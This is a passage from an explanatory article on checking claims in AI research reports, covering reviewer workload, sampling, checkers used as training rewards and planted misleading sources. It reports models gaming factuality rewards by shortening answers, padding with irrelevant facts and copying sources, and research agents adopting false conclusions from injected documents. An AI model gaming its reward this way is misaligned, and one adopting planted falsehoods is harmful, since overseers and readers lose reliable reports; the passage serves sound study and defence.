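The agent alone was right on about 73% of items, so the expert and agent together did better than either did separately. The experts also avoided simply deferring to the agent, a danger when people edit a model's grades. They knew that both they and the agents made mistakes, and their full pay depended on the hidden items.

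Repeated exposure could explain part of the gain, because no comparison group checked the claims a second time without an agent. The last row shows that the experts fixed none of the shared mistakes, but this is weak evidence against repeated exposure. Only disagreements went to audit, so the experts may never have looked at those items again.

A version without people provides better evidence for auditing. When one agent chose between its own verdict and another agent's, its choices were more accurate than the other agent's original verdicts in every pairing. The agents had no earlier rounds to learn from, so practice can't explain this. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the gain came from having two sets of evidence to compare.

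Nearly 20 of the 30 points of improvement came in round 1, with the weakest agent. Stronger agents probably account for much of the rest, but each stronger agent also added a round, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The inserted errors may also have been easier to catch than natural ones if they clashed with the rest of the report.

The three audit rounds together took less expert time than the original checking, about a third of the total. The number of claims needing an expert's attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. In a simulation where experts settled only a random three-quarters of the disputes, the final figure was still 89.5%.

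### How much does the reviewer have to read?

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It flags 9 of the 10 unsupported claims and 19 of the 190 supported ones. The reviewer then has 28 claims to read, about a third of which are unsupported. At four minutes each, roughly what Seo and colleagues needed to inspect an item, checking them takes just under two hours, compared with more than 13 for the whole report.

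An accuracy of 90% is optimistic for a checker. At 75%, which is close to the balanced accuracy of many checkers on mixed collections, it would flag 55 claims, including seven or eight of the errors.

A second checker can reduce the reviewer's work or catch more errors, depending on how the reviewer uses it. If it is also right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, the averages are:

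| What the reviewer reads | Claims to read | Unsupported claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 200 | 10 |
| Claims flagged by one checker | 28 | 9 |
| Claims flagged by both checkers | 10 | 8.1 |
| Claims flagged by either checker | 46 | 9.9 |
| 28 claims chosen at random | 28 | 1.4 |

Requiring both checkers to flag a claim cuts the reading by nearly two-thirds and misses about one more error. However, two language models often make the same mistakes. If the second checker repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the reviewer would have about 18 claims to read instead of 10, and if it always agreed with the first, adding it would make no difference.

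The reviewer also makes mistakes. If they handled the 28 flags as well as the experts handled disputes in round 1, they would confirm about seven of the nine real errors and wrongly reject about three of the 19 supported claims.

Reading only flagged claims never reveals what the checker misses. Huang and colleagues chose claims for their experts by a method that leaves some room for this. They rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5 and took most of the sample from the top two levels, which contain claims that the report's argument depends on. Within each level, a claim that an automatic checker had accepted got a weight of 1, and a claim it had doubted got a higher weight ρ. The chance of drawing claim j is then

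P(j) = wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ

where w is the weight and the sum runs over all the claims at that level.

Suppose the reviewer of the 200-claim report has time for only 20 claims, and all claims are equally important. With ρ = 5, the sample would contain about eight flagged and twelve unflagged claims, and the reviewer would find 2.7 unsupported claims on average. The reviewer would find one in a random sample of 20, and 6.4 by reading only flagged claims. Weighted sampling therefore finds less than half as many errors as reading only flagged claims, but it lets the reviewer check some of the claims the checker accepted.

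In a single report, a random sample of twelve unflagged claims tells the reviewer little, because only one of the 172 unflagged claims is unsupported and the sample would probably miss it. But over 100 similar reports, the reviewer would read about 1,200 unflagged claims and find about seven missed errors, enough to estimate roughly how often the checker fails. A claim's importance matters in every report, because an error in the main conclusion does more harm than one in a background detail.

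### What happens when the checker becomes the reward?

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model that writes the reports. This training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the model may learn to use evidence better or to get around the check.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the answers became much shorter and less detailed, because that score ignores omissions. When they also rewarded detail, the model added correct facts that did not address the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

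Their final reward combines three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims, and F is the number that the checker marks as supported. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

Suppose one answer has nine claims, all supported, and another has 50 claims, 40 of them supported. The first term is 0.90 for the short answer and 0.78 for the long one. With λ = 0.1, the detail term raises these to 1.13 and 1.16, so the long answer scores higher despite its ten unsupported claims. The detail term discourages omission, but it can also reward a model for including errors along with extra facts.

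The combined reward cut the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six sets of questions. The answers also contained 23% more supported facts and remained about as helpful. The final test used the original version of the same checker, so an error that both versions miss would still count as an improvement.

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite's reward model on human ratings, then collected new ratings from people, so the evidence that it helped doesn't depend on the reward model itself. On questions asking for an explanation, training against the reward model raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 36% to 46%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it to 67%. But as the trained model chose from more candidates, its answers to these questions became less plausible, a sign that it was beginning to increase its reward at the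 expense of answer quality.

A model can also easily pass a support check by copying its source. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered, almost word for word from its source, that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. This one case doesn't show that training caused the copying, but a reward based only on support would have given this answer the maximum score.

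Training also makes the checker less useful for oversight. In the 200-claim example, suppose training removes the nine unsupported claims that the checker can detect. The report then has one error instead of ten, but the checker can't detect the one that remains. An overseer therefore needs a different check that was not used in training, and people to read some of the claims.

### What would a perfect grounding check still miss?

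Even a checker that never made a mistake would accept a claim supported by a misleading selection of evidence. If a report cites a study accurately but omits several failed attempts to replicate it, every sentence can still be grounded. Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues suggest debate, in which another agent looks for evidence against the claim. The reviewer would then see evidence that the agent writing the report has no incentive to include.

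A perfect grounding check would also accept a faithful account of a false source, as with the hot dog championship. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how easily such sources can mislead research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a conclusion they had confirmed was false and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts from institutions of high, medium or low authority. The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search all agreed that it was misleading. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three different models.

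Without the documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% of reports presented that conclusion as their own finding. Three documents raised this only to 61.0%, and adding more had no further effect. A judge model classified the reports, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the misleading document looked like a paper from a high-authority institution, 46.2% when it looked like a paper from a low-authority institution, and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. The document's rank in the search results made almost no difference. Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document appeared at the start of the research, and in 85.5% when it appeared just before the final writing. Agents that saw the document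 early had more chances to find something that contradicted it.

All three models that powered the agents were among the five that had identified every document as misleading when asked about it directly, but they often failed to question the falsehood during a longer task. The experiment doesn't show how often agents meet such documents on the ordinary web, because the researchers put them where the agents would find them.

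Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports. Telling the agent to verify evidence during its research reduced the rate to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a separate agent recheck the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, the rate was 15% for the best model and 62% for the worst, which did better with either defence alone. The rechecking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

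Checking claims against the wider literature can catch some false sources, but it costs more. The specialised agent in *DeepFact* does this for about $1.16 a claim, or $232 for a 200-claim report. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost of the report to about $42 but lowers accuracy from 83% to 76%. Both accuracy figures may be too high, because experts had accepted some of the same agent's corrections into the labels used to grade it.
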